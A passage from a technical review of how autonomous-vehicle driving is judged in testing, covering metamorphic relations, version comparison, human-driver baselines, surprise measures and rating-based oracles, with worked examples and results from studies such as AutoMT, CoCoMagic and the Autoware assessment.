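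PlanFuzz's changes are easier than Decictor's to defend as ones that should not matter. Few people would argue that a box outside the lane justifies stopping in the lane for ever. Decictor also adds moving vehicles, and a sensible driver may well respond to a vehicle that never gets in the way, because the driver doesn't know what it will do next. Decictor uses the vehicle's full future route to establish that it is harmless, but the tested car doesn't have that information.

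The two tools also flag different behaviour. One flags a permanent stop on a clear road, which is nearly always wrong. The other flags a change of path, but the new path might be just as good, so somebody has to judge whether it is.

Decictor's results fit this explanation. In the lane-following scenario, where the added objects that mattered were mostly stationary, the authors confirmed every case. This situation is also the closest to PlanFuzz's invariants. In U-turns and left turns, where a car can often choose between several reasonable paths, they confirmed fewer than half of the cases.

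A tester who wants few false alarms can use narrow relations, but will find fewer kinds of bad driving. For example, PlanFuzz would have missed most of the confirmed detours that Decictor found, because the car never stopped.

### An easier scene should not produce worse driving

Both tools require the car to keep doing what it did before. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) proposes a looser relation. The scene is made easier, for example by removing a car from the road ahead, and the tested car may change lanes, speed up or do anything else, as long as it does not fail more often.

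The argument is short. Let $s$ be the original scene and $t$ the easier one. Write $P(s)$ for the probability that the tested system crashes in $s$, and $P^*(s)$ for the lowest crash probability that any driver could achieve there. Scene $t$ is easier in the sense that whatever a driver can achieve in $s$, some driver can also achieve in $t$, so $P^*(t) \leq P^*(s)$. If the tested system crashes more often in $t$ than in $s$, then

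$$P^*(t) \leq P^*(s) \leq P(s) < P(t).$$

Some driver could therefore do better in $t$ than the tested system does, and its extra crashes there were avoidable.

This avoids the false alarms that a plain collision check raises for unavoidable crashes. In a moon-landing game that Eniser and colleagues used as a second test, at least half of the failures were unavoidable.

The driving test was a simple game in which a trained network steers a car along a two-lane highway with a slow lane and a fast one. The game was small enough to work out exactly which situations contained an avoidable failure. Each experiment had 588.7 of these on average, and testing with the relation found 553.2 of them, or 94%.

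A stricter rule requires the network to choose the same action in the easier scene. In a version of the test that fixed the random behaviour of the traffic, this rule found 40.3 genuine faults, compared with 71.2 for the relation based on results. The stricter rule compares only the network's next action, so it misses mistakes that come a few seconds later. It can also flag a harmless change of action.

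The proof assumes exact probabilities, but the researchers estimated them from 50 runs each. If a car crashes in one of 50 runs with the extra vehicle and three of 50 without it, the difference could easily be luck. The risk of a chance result grows because the tool compares each scene with up to 500 harder versions and needs only one to have a lower estimate. Eniser and colleagues left proper statistical bounds to future work.

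Their relation concerned crashes, but a tester could use journey time instead and check that removing a double-parked van does not make the trip longer. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) applies the idea to any suboptimal behaviour and generates the easier scenes automatically, but only for abstract planning problems, not for driving.

On a real street it can be hard to tell which scene is easier. Without the van, a lorry it had been holding back in a side road may pull out in front of the tested car. The longer trip would then not be the tested car's fault.

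### Relations on passenger experience

Other relations use measurements that a passenger would notice. Valle, in *Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the time to reach the destination and the sideways offset, which is how far the car's position across the road shifts between the start and end of the drive. Three changes to the test and two measurements gave six relations:

| Change | Journey time should be | Sideways offset should be |
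|---|---|---|
| Raise the car's target speed | The same or shorter | The same or larger |
| Put another obstacle in its path | The same or longer | About the same |
| Swap the start and destination | About the same | About the same |

Valle deliberately put eight defects into a simulated car to measure how many an oracle could detect. With 20 starting tests, the six relations together detected all eight. Raising the speed exposed five, and each of the other two changes exposed seven.

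Eight seeded faults in one small model are weak evidence, and Valle did not report how often the relations flagged the car before the faults were added. Some of the relations would also cause false alarms in a city. Swapping the start and destination can replace a quick right turn with a long wait to turn left, or send the car around a one-way system.

Relations that only require the journey to take the same time or longer can also miss gross failures. If a tester adds an obstacle and the car waits behind it for 50 minutes, the relation is still satisfied because the journey took longer. An upper limit would catch this, but the tester would again have to choose a number.

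These measurements can still add to a plain success check. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) reports more than 11,000 simulated runs of robots that handle objects. It concludes that ordinary checks are better at establishing whether the robot completed its task, while metamorphic relations give information about how it did so. Metamorphic relations would probably also give information about an erratic taxi ride that passes a success check because the taxi arrived.

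### Extracting relations from traffic rules

People have to invent all of these relations, and most studies use only a handful. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) automated this step with large language models. They collected 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules and had the models rewrite each in a fixed form with a type of road, a change to the scene and an expected response. For example, the rule about stopping at a red light became: given that the car is approaching an intersection, when a red light appears, then the car should slow down.

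Several models wrote a version of each relation, and AutoMT kept the one that scored best on a consistency check. Three experts then compared the relations with the original rules, and agreed or strongly agreed that they matched in 93% of ratings for Germany and 94% for California.

AutoMT takes a short clip from a recorded drive. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, describes the scene, and the system picks a suitable relation. An image editor then adds the red light, pedestrian or snow, and a video model turns the edited picture into a new clip. The researchers fed both clips to six driving networks and compared the resulting speeds and steering angles.

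Automatic checks accepted only 41% of the German clips and 48% of the Californian ones as valid, mostly because the editor had not made the requested change. Clips made from hand-written relations did no better overall, at 50% and 39%, so editing the images was a bigger obstacle than writing the relations. Newer image and video tools would probably help.

Depending on the network and country, AutoMT's relations flagged between 9% and 28% of the valid clips, compared with 5% to 16% for the handwritten ones. More flags are useful only if they are right. Liang and colleagues showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's response was reasonable:

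| | Drivers found the response unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation flagged it | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation passed it | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The relations and the drivers agreed in 66.2% of cases, but they would have agreed in about half by chance, given how often each flagged a case. A third of the relations' flags were false alarms, and the relations missed about two fifths of the responses that drivers rejected. The drivers also agreed only modestly with each other, so no oracle could have matched them all.

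Two of the disagreements show what went wrong. In one, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but the drivers thought the speed was fine. In the other, AutoMT added a red light and the network slowed slightly. This satisfied the relation, which only required slowing down, but the drivers wanted the car to stop.

### When a harmless change is not harmless

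The experts who reviewed AutoMT's relations found that some were wrong in certain situations. Under one relation, a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already doing 40. Under another, it should keep its current speed when a green light appears, which is wrong if it is standing still. AutoMT tries to avoid such cases by matching each relation to suitable clips. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, treats the conditions under which a relation applies as part of its meaning, and notes that writing a relation and working out where it applies are separate tasks.

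The same problem affects changes that are supposed to have no effect. A traffic cone outside the lane may be litter, or it may mark the start of roadworks. A parked car's door may open, and a ball on the pavement may mean that a child is nearby. A good driver might slow down or move over for any of these, even if nothing happens, and a relation that requires identical driving will flag that driver.

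Cheng and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee that a change won't affect the best path, and that the car may choose another path that people would consider equally good. The methods above each have some protection against this. PlanFuzz restricts the changes and forbids only clear overreactions. Decictor ignores small deviations and leaves the final decision to people. Eniser and colleagues check only whether the result got worse.

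These protections still depend on somebody's judgement of what is harmless. The boxes in the Apollo example leave the car 34 centimetres of space on each side, but in the examples Cheng and colleagues use to introduce their method, the car keeps more than half a metre from every obstacle. A tester applying that standard would not have considered the boxes harmless and would never have tried them, even though the stop they cause is plainly wrong.

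Two drives can also differ for reasons unrelated to the change. Huai and colleagues' reruns showed that Apollo can drive the same scene well on most runs and badly on others. If it drives badly in 20% of runs, a tester who records a good run, adds a distant cone and runs the scenario once more has a 20% chance of a bad result even if the cone has no effect. The bad drive is still worth reporting, but an engineer who looked for a fault in how Apollo handles cones would be wasting time. Running both versions of the scene several times reduces the risk of wrongly blaming the cone.

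Errors may also come from the simulator or image editor. AutoMT's editor sometimes removed trees while adding pedestrians, and Zhang found errors in two driving simulators by applying metamorphic relations to the simulators themselves.

For these reasons, some researchers treat a broken relation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a defect. Zhang calls testing "metamorphic exploration" when the relation is only a guess about how the system should behave. One such test on Apollo seemed to reveal a defect, but the tester had misunderstood the system. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* likewise describes the signal from its metamorphic check as an indicator of inconsistent behaviour rather than a complete oracle.

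### Driving that is consistently bad

A car that always drives badly can satisfy every relation that requires its behaviour to stay the same. If it takes the same detour with and without the cone, the two paths match. A car that never moves would pass Decictor's overlap test, just as the program that always returns zero passes the sine test.

PlanFuzz and Decictor reduce this problem by starting from drives that are already good. This takes little work, because one approved drive can be used in many tests. In the Decictor experiments, each starting scenario led to about 185 runs in four hours, so people had to approve only six drives in advance to get verdicts on about 1,100 runs. They still had to review the flags afterwards.

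But the approval covers only what the reviewers noticed. If they approved the path but overlooked that the car braked too hard at every junction, comparing paths would not reveal it. The method also cannot start from a scene that the car always handles badly, because there is no good drive to compare with. A tester then needs a reference from outside the system, such as a different version of the software or a human driver. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) combines metamorphic relations with a comparison of versions.

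## What does comparison with another version or a human driver show?

A car that always stops between two boxes can pass any test that compares it only with itself. A tester can expose this behaviour by running the same scenario with an earlier version of its software, a rival system or a human driver. If the other driver goes between the boxes without stopping, the tester can investigate why the car stopped.

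### When two versions disagree

Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing, which William McKeeman described in a 1998 paper. A tester runs several comparable programs on the same inputs and treats any difference in their outputs as a possible sign of a bug. It works well for compilers because two correct compilers should turn the same source code into programs that behave alike.

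Two good drivers don't have to behave alike, so a difference in driving is harder to interpret:

| Old version | New version | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Undesirable | Difference |
| Undesirable | Acceptable | Difference |
| Acceptable | Acceptable, by another path | Difference |
| Undesirable | Undesirable in the same way | No difference |

A difference in behaviour between two versions may be an improvement, a regression or neither. Comparison also misses any fault that both versions share. Seven of the planning flaws that Wan and colleagues found were in both Apollo 3.0 and Apollo 5.0, so comparing those two versions would probably have revealed none of the seven.

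If an update changes how the system drives and the change wasn't announced, the difference counts as a finding even if both styles of driving are acceptable. But a retrained network may drive slightly differently almost everywhere, so testers still need a way to pick out the differences that matter.

### Comparing violations instead of drives

Yousefizadeh and colleagues' tool, CoCoMagic, compares two versions of a driving system using metamorphic relations. It runs both versions with and without a scene change, measures how badly each breaks the relation, and looks for tests where the two measurements differ widely.

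The measure comes from CoCoMEGA, the same team's earlier tool for testing a single version. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) explains that CoCoMEGA first lines up the speed records of the two drives, so that a stop at eight seconds in one can match a stop at ten seconds in the other. It then checks only the period when the relation should apply, for example while a pedestrian is near. The size of the violation, $E$, is the average amount by which the car misses the required response.

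Suppose a relation requires the car to drive at least 1 m/s slower when a tester adds a pedestrian ahead. Then

$$E = \text{speed with pedestrian} - \text{speed without} + 1.$$

A negative value means that the car slowed by more than the relation requires, so CoCoMagic counts it as zero. The score of a test is the gap between the two versions:

$$\text{Diff} = \left|\max(E_{\text{new}}, 0) - \max(E_{\text{old}}, 0)\right|.$$

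Here is how an old version would compare with two possible updates:

| Version | Speed without pedestrian (m/s) | Speed with pedestrian (m/s) | $E$ | Diff from old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6 | 4 | −1 | – |
| Update A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Update B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Update A no longer slows for the pedestrian, which is clearly worse. Update B gets the same score, although it passes the pedestrian more slowly than the old version did. It breaks the relation only because it was already driving slowly. A higher violation therefore shows only that the update is worse by that relation, not that it drives worse overall. Yousefizadeh and colleagues accept this and let people decide whether to block a release.

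Lining up the speed records stops small shifts in timing from causing false alarms, but it can also hide a wait that has become a few seconds longer.

### Searching with two populations

Each test consists of a scenario and a scene change, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. CoCoMagic uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates, combines and alters them, and tries again. It evolves the scenarios in one population and the scene changes in another:

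1. It pairs each scenario with a few scene changes saved from earlier rounds, and each scene change with a few saved scenarios.
2. It runs every new pair on both versions and calculates the difference in violations.
3. It gives each scenario, and each scene change, the score of its best pairing.
4. It saves the top scorer in each population along with some that are very different from it, and breeds the next round.

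A scenario therefore scores well if even one scene change makes the two versions diverge in it.

Left alone, such a search may drift towards bizarre scenes. CoCoMagic compares each test with about 800 scenes recorded while the driving system drove around simulated towns. If the distance $d$ to the nearest recorded scene is above a limit $\theta$, it reduces the score:

$$\text{penalised score} = \frac{\text{score}}{e^{6.66\,(d - \theta)}}.$$

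Exceeding the limit by 0.1 roughly halves the score, and exceeding it by 0.5 divides it by 28.

This is a fairly loose standard of realism, because only one of the two scenes, the original or the changed one, has to resemble a recording. The recordings also come from a simulator, so the constraint favours scenes like those the system has already encountered in simulation, and these may differ from real streets.

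### What retraining changed in Interfuser

Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested Interfuser, a trained network that drives in CARLA using camera and lidar data. The old version was the published one, and they made the new version by retraining it on extra data. They gave each search method a budget of 500 simulated tests and repeated the experiment ten times:

| | CoCoMagic | Ordinary genetic algorithm | Random search |
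|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in violations | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Highest difference | 3.80 | about 1.95 | about 2.35 |
| Average time (hours) | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

CoCoMagic also found distinct cases sooner in most settings. The ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenarios and scene changes as a single population, did better only when the researchers accepted mild differences and required the cases to be very unlike each other.

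In one case, the car crosses an intersection in clear weather, and the scene change adds rain and a pedestrian on the crosswalk. The old version slows and stops at a safe distance, but the retrained version keeps its speed and passes close to the pedestrian. This finding is valuable, but passing that close is a safety failure rather than subtle undesirable behaviour.

The choice of relations makes such findings likely. All five relations in the main experiment require the car to slow down, for example at night, in rain or when a pedestrian appears. A version that stopped needlessly whenever it rained would satisfy the rain relation. These relations can therefore reveal that an update made the car drive too aggressively, but not too cautiously.

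A second group of six relations requires the steering to stay the same when, for instance, the size of an obstacle changes. The search produced similar results for these. These relations could expose erratic steering, but a larger obstacle may require a wider swerve, so some violations would be reasonable driving.

CoCoMagic reran promising tests to filter out random variation. Of 412 differences that first looked large enough, 53 (12.9%) disappeared when it took the median of three runs. The researchers call these false positives, but the term covers only differences that did not recur. Some of the remaining 359 may still be differences that nobody would mind.

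Applying the penalty and starting the search from recorded scenes made the tests more realistic but less revealing. Compared with a search that did neither, the average distance to the nearest recording fell by 47%, but the number of distinct cases also fell by 34% and the average difference in violations by 35%.

### Rules that explain a divergence

A list of several hundred diverging tests doesn't tell an engineer what the update changed. CoCoMagic summarises them with RuleFit, an existing method that grows many small decision trees to predict the difference between versions. It turns the branches into if-then rules and keeps the most useful ones, here at most 30. Some of the rules for Interfuser were:

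| Condition | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| The car is moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left is extremely close | Worse |
| The car is moving and a stationary obstacle ahead is extremely close | Worse |
| A pedestrian on the left is moving to the right | Better |
| The car is moving slowly in very dark conditions | Better |

The update therefore improved some responses and worsened others, which an average over all tests would hide. "Better" and "worse" refer only to the relations that require slowing down.

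The rules were off by 0.71 on average when they predicted the difference in new cases, which is nearly half the average difference that CoCoMagic found. They are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting what will happen. The best alternative was off by 0.67, but it used about 2,000 branches, too many for an engineer to read.

Four industry experts rated ten rules on a five-point scale. They gave an average of 4.0 for how easy the rules were to understand and 3.8 for how much the rules helped narrow down further testing. The study did not test whether the experts could use the rules to find and fix a fault, which would have been stronger evidence.

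### Turning human driving into zones

An older version of the software often has the same faults as the newer one, so comparing the two can miss them. Comparing the software with a human driver can reveal these shared faults, but people drive differently, so matching one person's drive is a poor test. It is better to measure the responses of many people to the same kind of situation and treat the usual range as normal.

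Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this approach to assess Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. They sorted each response into one of five zones. These are some of their boundaries:

| Measure | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
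| Headway to the car in front (s) | under 0.5 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9–2.2 | 2.2–3 | over 3 |
| Wait after a pedestrian has cleared the car's path (s) | under 1 | 1–1.5 | 1.5–2 | 2–5 | 5 or more |
| Time to regain speed after another car cuts in (s) | under 4 | 4–8 | 8–16 | 16–30 | 30 or more |
| Gap when stopped behind a car (m) | under 0 | 0–1 | 1–3 | 3–5 | over 5 |

Headway is the gap divided by the following car's speed, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 metres has a headway of 1.5 seconds.

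The boundaries of the zones are based partly on human driving and partly on expert judgement. The normal range for headway fits recordings of human drivers, who average 1.42 seconds, and its lower limit comes from German traffic law. The thresholds for the wait after a pedestrian come from earlier research on traffic conflicts. The researchers set other boundaries themselves, including the distance at which the car should start to brake behind a stopping vehicle.

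### Six passes out of fourteen

Liu and colleagues tested 14 competencies, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. They ran 783 test cases three times each in simulation, and gave the driving system the exact positions of other road users so that perception errors could not affect the results. They used human recordings to set the difficulty of most cases and left out cases that would need harder braking than people or tyres can manage, which largely avoids blaming the car for crashes that nobody could have prevented.

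Autoware passed six competencies and failed eight, where a pass meant no collision in any run. It did worst when a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, with 79% of runs ending in a collision. On laps of a simulated town, it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Autoware is an open platform that researchers use widely, so these figures are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

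The zones are more informative about subtle behaviour, because they show how the car drove in the competencies it passed:

| Competency passed | How the car drove |
|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Too cautious in 81% of runs during the cut-in; normal in all runs afterwards |
| Following a car | Ultra-conservative in every run, both at steady speed and when stopping |
| A car drifts in from the next lane | Aggressive in 51% of runs during the encroachment; normal in 95% afterwards |
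| A pedestrian uses a crosswalk | Too cautious in 71% of runs after the pedestrian had crossed |
| A stopped car partly blocks the lane | Stopped too far away in 67% of runs |
| A traffic light turns yellow | Normal in every run |

All of these runs would pass a collision check. Over-caution was worst in car following, where the median headway was 8.5 seconds. At 8 m/s (18 miles per hour), that is a gap of 68 metres. Other drivers would soon fill a gap that size, and a queue of such cars would leave most of the road empty.

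In the cut-in runs, Autoware had a different problem. It braked about as hard for a car that barely affected it as for one that called for an emergency stop. Its average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run, although the researchers calculated that the braking needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². A comfort limit of 4 m/s² would not catch this fault, because no run's average came close to that limit. A tester can find it only by comparing the braking with what the situation required.

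### After the conflict

Most driving tests end once the danger has passed, but a car can then crawl along or wait for no reason. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how long the car took to resume normal driving.

Recovery time after a cut-in was measured from the end of the other vehicle's lane change until the car was back to 90% of its earlier speed. A very short time suggests that the car hardly braked, and a very long one suggests that it braked too much or was slow to accelerate again. In all 108 runs the car took between 13.9 and 15.3 seconds, which counts as normal.

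This result depends heavily on the upper limit of 16 seconds. If the limit were 14 seconds, most of the runs would count as too slow. The limit comes from studies of how long human drivers take to return to normal car following after another car cuts in, which is not quite the same as regaining 90% of their speed.

At crosswalks, the researchers timed the gap between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car entering it. In 93% of runs, the car waited more than two seconds. This wait may be a small annoyance at one crosswalk, but it adds up on a street with many.

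For the stopped car that partly blocks the lane, the test measured only how far away Autoware stopped. If Autoware stopped two metres behind the car and stayed there for an hour, its behaviour would count as normal. To catch that, the test would also need to measure how long people take to drive around such an obstacle.

The laps of the simulated town revealed two needless stops of this kind. In one, another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it, and an error left Autoware stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. In the other, Autoware stopped on a green light and blocked the intersection because its prediction module ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light.

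### Waymo's attentive driver

An earlier Waymo paper, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), compares the company's system with human driving, concentrating on collisions. The human driver is represented by a model of someone who is sober and watching the road, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

The tests cover conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light. The model first needs a response time, which is difficult to define on a real road because there is often no clear moment when the danger begins. Waymo's researchers start the clock when the other road user begins to do something surprising. They fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

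$$\text{response time} = a + b \times \text{ramp-up time},$$

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. With invented values of $a = 0.5$ seconds and $b = 0.6$, the model responds after 0.8 seconds to a car that swerves across in half a second, and after 2.3 seconds to one that drifts across over three seconds.

Once the model responds, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. A person would have to choose one without knowing how it would end. The model is also always attentive, which no real driver is, so it sets a higher standard than the average person meets. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

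Waymo's system passes if it does at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar scenarios. It can do worse than the model in individual scenarios. Waymo makes the test stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists by reducing $a$.

This is a demanding test of emergency responses, but it shows very little about needless caution. Every scenario contains a conflict, and the researchers avoid adding many that the model would handle easily, so the tests include little ordinary driving. The collision count also excludes crashes in which another vehicle hits only the rear of the tested car, or hits it while it is stationary. If the car stopped too abruptly and the driver behind hit it, the count would not change, although the separate injury measure could still include the crash.

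### Measuring surprise

Surprise can be used to check the tested car's own movements, as well as to decide when to start the clock. If the car stops on an open road, the driver behind will probably be surprised, even if nobody has written a rule about when to stop.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), by Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, all at Waymo, describes a way to score how surprising a vehicle's movement is. A network trained on recorded traffic gives a probability to each position the vehicle could be in a second or two later. The movement is surprising if the vehicle ends up somewhere to which the network gave a low probability.

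The standard measure is surprisal, $-\log P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the probability of what actually happened. It has an awkward property, which is that even the most expected outcome gets a score above zero. The researchers therefore propose residual information, which compares the outcome with the most likely one:

$$h(x) = \log \frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose the network expects a car on a clear road to keep going with probability 0.70, slow down with probability 0.25 and stop with probability 0.05. Using natural logarithms:

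| What the car does | Surprisal | Residual information |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 0.36 | 0 |
| Slows down | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| Stops | 3.00 | 2.64 |

Residual information also works better than surprisal for exact positions. To calculate surprisal, a tester has to divide the road into small cells, and smaller cells make every outcome look more surprising. Residual information uses a ratio, so the cell size largely cancels out.

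A second new measure, antithesis, compares two predictions about the same future moment, one made before the latest movement and one after. It counts only outcomes that seemed unlikely before and have become more likely. It can respond early, because hard braking changes a car's predicted position before it changes the current position much. It also stays low whether a car with its indicator on changes lane or carries on, since a driver behind would be prepared for both.

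Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried the measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. They propose using such measures to judge how predictably an autonomous car drives. But they picked both events for being surprising, so the test can't show how often the measures would raise a false alarm in ordinary driving.

A surprising movement may also be correct. One of their examples is a driver who slams on the brakes for a pedestrian whom the driver behind hadn't seen. A tester would have to check whether there was a good reason for the movement, just as they would if the car exceeded a limit on braking.

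Surprise scores are likely to miss failures that involve long stops. The score is high when a car first stops for no reason, but once the car has been standing for a while, the network will probably predict that it will stay there. A robotaxi that blocks a street for 50 minutes might therefore score highly for only a few seconds.

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) estimates how much other road users would have to change their movements if, for example, a vehicle braked suddenly. The estimate rates the scenario rather than the driver, and could help testers choose scenes in which a needless stop would disrupt many people. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a simulated human driver that acts on predictions of what other road users will do. It became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic when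 the researchers removed the part that bases those predictions on driving norms. Autoware's stop on a green light seems to have had a similar cause, since Autoware did not predict that the other driver would obey a red light.

### When human driving is the wrong standard

People often drive badly, and a range based on their habits can make a bad habit count as normal. Liu and colleagues note that driving manuals recommend a headway of three seconds. On their scale, a car that follows this advice is at the border between conservative and ultra-conservative, while one with a one-second headway is normal. Waymo's model partly avoids this problem by assuming an attentive, sober driver. But agreeing that drivers should pay attention is much easier than agreeing on how long an ideal driver would wait after a pedestrian has crossed.

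An autonomous car may also have good reason to drive differently from a human. In 98 of the 108 cut-in runs, Autoware began braking with no measurable delay, which no person could do. One of the main measures in those runs is how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. Its normal range lies between the results for two reference drivers, one who reacts instantly and one who reacts after 1.5 seconds. A car that reacts instantly and leaves slightly more room than the faster reference driver counts as conservative, even if its passengers are comfortable and it doesn't delay anyone. But other road users still expect human driving, so an unusual style can cause trouble even when it is sensible in itself.

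Many human drivers fall outside the normal zones too. Liu and colleagues set the normal time for returning to the lane after dodging an oncoming car at 3 to 8 seconds, based roughly on the middle 40% of human lane changes. About three in ten human lane changes take longer. Even more drivers fall outside when several measures are used at once. If a person had an 80% chance of being normal on each of three independent measures, the chance of being normal on all three would be 51%. Scoring human drivers the same way would show how often the method flags ordinary driving.

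An average can also describe a way of driving that nobody uses. If drivers typically wait one second after a pedestrian has crossed in one city and three seconds in another, the combined average is two seconds, which would seem slow in the first city and pushy in the second. The law also varies, so a car that leaves 1.2 metres when passing a cyclist could be lawful in the many US states that require 0.9 metres but not in German towns, where the minimum is 1.5 metres.

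A tester could build separate zones for each city, given enough recordings from each. The developer would then have to decide which local habits to copy. If most drivers in a city roll slowly through stop signs, a car that obeys the law by stopping completely will look abnormal there and may annoy the people behind it.

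## Can human judgement of driving be turned into an automatic judge?

Recordings of human driving show what people do, including their bad habits. To find out what people approve of, a tester can ask them for their opinions of recorded drives, then build a program that predicts their opinions of new ones. The program may be a few limits on braking and steering, or a large AI model that analyses the scene.

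### From ratings to measurements

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), used simple measurements taken from research on human drivers, much of which studies how driving gets worse when people are drowsy or distracted. From 281 papers they collected 126 metrics, such as how much a car's speed varies or how far it strays from the centre of its lane.

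Many of these metrics need other traffic, several lanes or road signs. The researchers used the Udacity simulator, which had one car on an empty road, so they dropped those metrics and some that were rare in the literature, leaving 26. They made this selection before anyone had rated a drive, based largely on what the simulator could measure, so the 26 may not be the metrics that best match human opinion.

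Sixty-three licensed drivers watched 10- to 15-second clips and rated the driving from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent). A trained network called DAVE-2 drove in about half of the clips, and a deliberately damaged copy of it drove in the rest. Each clip had about five raters, who agreed only modestly. Most groups of raters had a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

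The researchers then calculated how closely each metric followed the average rating. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings fell in exact proportion as the metric rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. These are four of the results:

| Metric | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
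| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Average speed | −0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Average steering angle | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Distance from the lane centre was the best predictor, but it accounts for only about 41% of the variation in ratings ($0.64^2 \approx 0.41$). Raters disliked large steering angles on the lake track and seemed to prefer them on the jungle track, which has much tighter bends. A single limit on steering angle would therefore be wrong on at least one track.

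Of the 26 metrics, 25 had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on at least one track, but only 13 did across all tracks together. Testing 26 metrics on each of three tracks would produce about four significant correlations by chance.

### Choosing the thresholds

The oracle passes a stretch of road if every metric $m_i$ stays within its threshold $t_i$:

$$m_1 \leq t_1 \ \wedge\ \ldots\ \wedge\ m_n \leq t_n.$$

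To choose the thresholds, Jahangirova and colleagues used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The undamaged network must pass, and networks with seeded faults should fail on as many stretches as possible. Their own small example has three metrics and two stretches:

| | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good network, stretch A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
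| Good network, stretch B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Faulty network, stretch A | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Faulty network, stretch B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the good network must never set off an alarm, the best thresholds are its highest values: 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The faulty network then fails on stretch A but passes on stretch B. If the tester tolerates one false alarm, the solver can ignore the good network's drive on B and lower the thresholds to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The faulty network now fails on both stretches.

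The researchers wanted small oracles, so they ranked the metrics by a statistical method that favours those carrying the most independent information. The ranking did not depend on how strongly each metric matched the ratings. Average distance from the lane centre matched them best, but it ranked 22nd out of 23 and was not used in any oracle. The seven-metric oracle included variation in speed, which had a correlation of −0.03 with the ratings. Human opinion therefore had little influence on the final oracles, which mostly check whether a car drives like the undamaged network.

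### Catching seeded faults

The researchers set the thresholds using DAVE-2 and its faulty versions, then tested the oracles on a different network, Chauffeur, and 33 faulty versions of it. They had already removed every faulty version that crashed or crossed a line, so a basic check would have missed all 33. Some of the results were:

| Metrics in the oracle | False alarms allowed when setting thresholds | False alarms on Chauffeur | Faulty versions caught |
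|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 100% |
| 5 | 7% | 0% | 64% |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 73% |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The study highlights the oracles that caught between 73% and 100% of the faulty versions with 0% to 7% false alarms. The last row shows how much the results depend on the settings. The seemingly cautious choice of allowing no false alarms on DAVE-2 produced false alarms on 39% of Chauffeur's stretches. The study identified the good settings from the Chauffeur results, which a tester with a new system would not have.

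The 100% figure for two metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks. A faulty version counts as caught if it sets off an alarm on at least one stretch of the track. The undamaged Chauffeur set off alarms on two stretches, so it would count as faulty by the same rule. The seven-metric oracle that caught 73% with no false alarms is better evidence that the method can separate good networks from bad ones.

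Nobody rated the 33 faulty versions, so the study assumes that they drove worse. The car only had to stay in lane on an empty road at 16 to 48 km/h, so it never had to stop for an obstacle such as a cardboard box. The study leaves open whether such thresholds would work in traffic.

### What people notice in simulated tests

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues compared human opinion with a common simulator check that fails a car for leaving its lane (*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, 2024). Fifty people watched simulated drives, some through a virtual-reality headset, and rated how safe each seemed.

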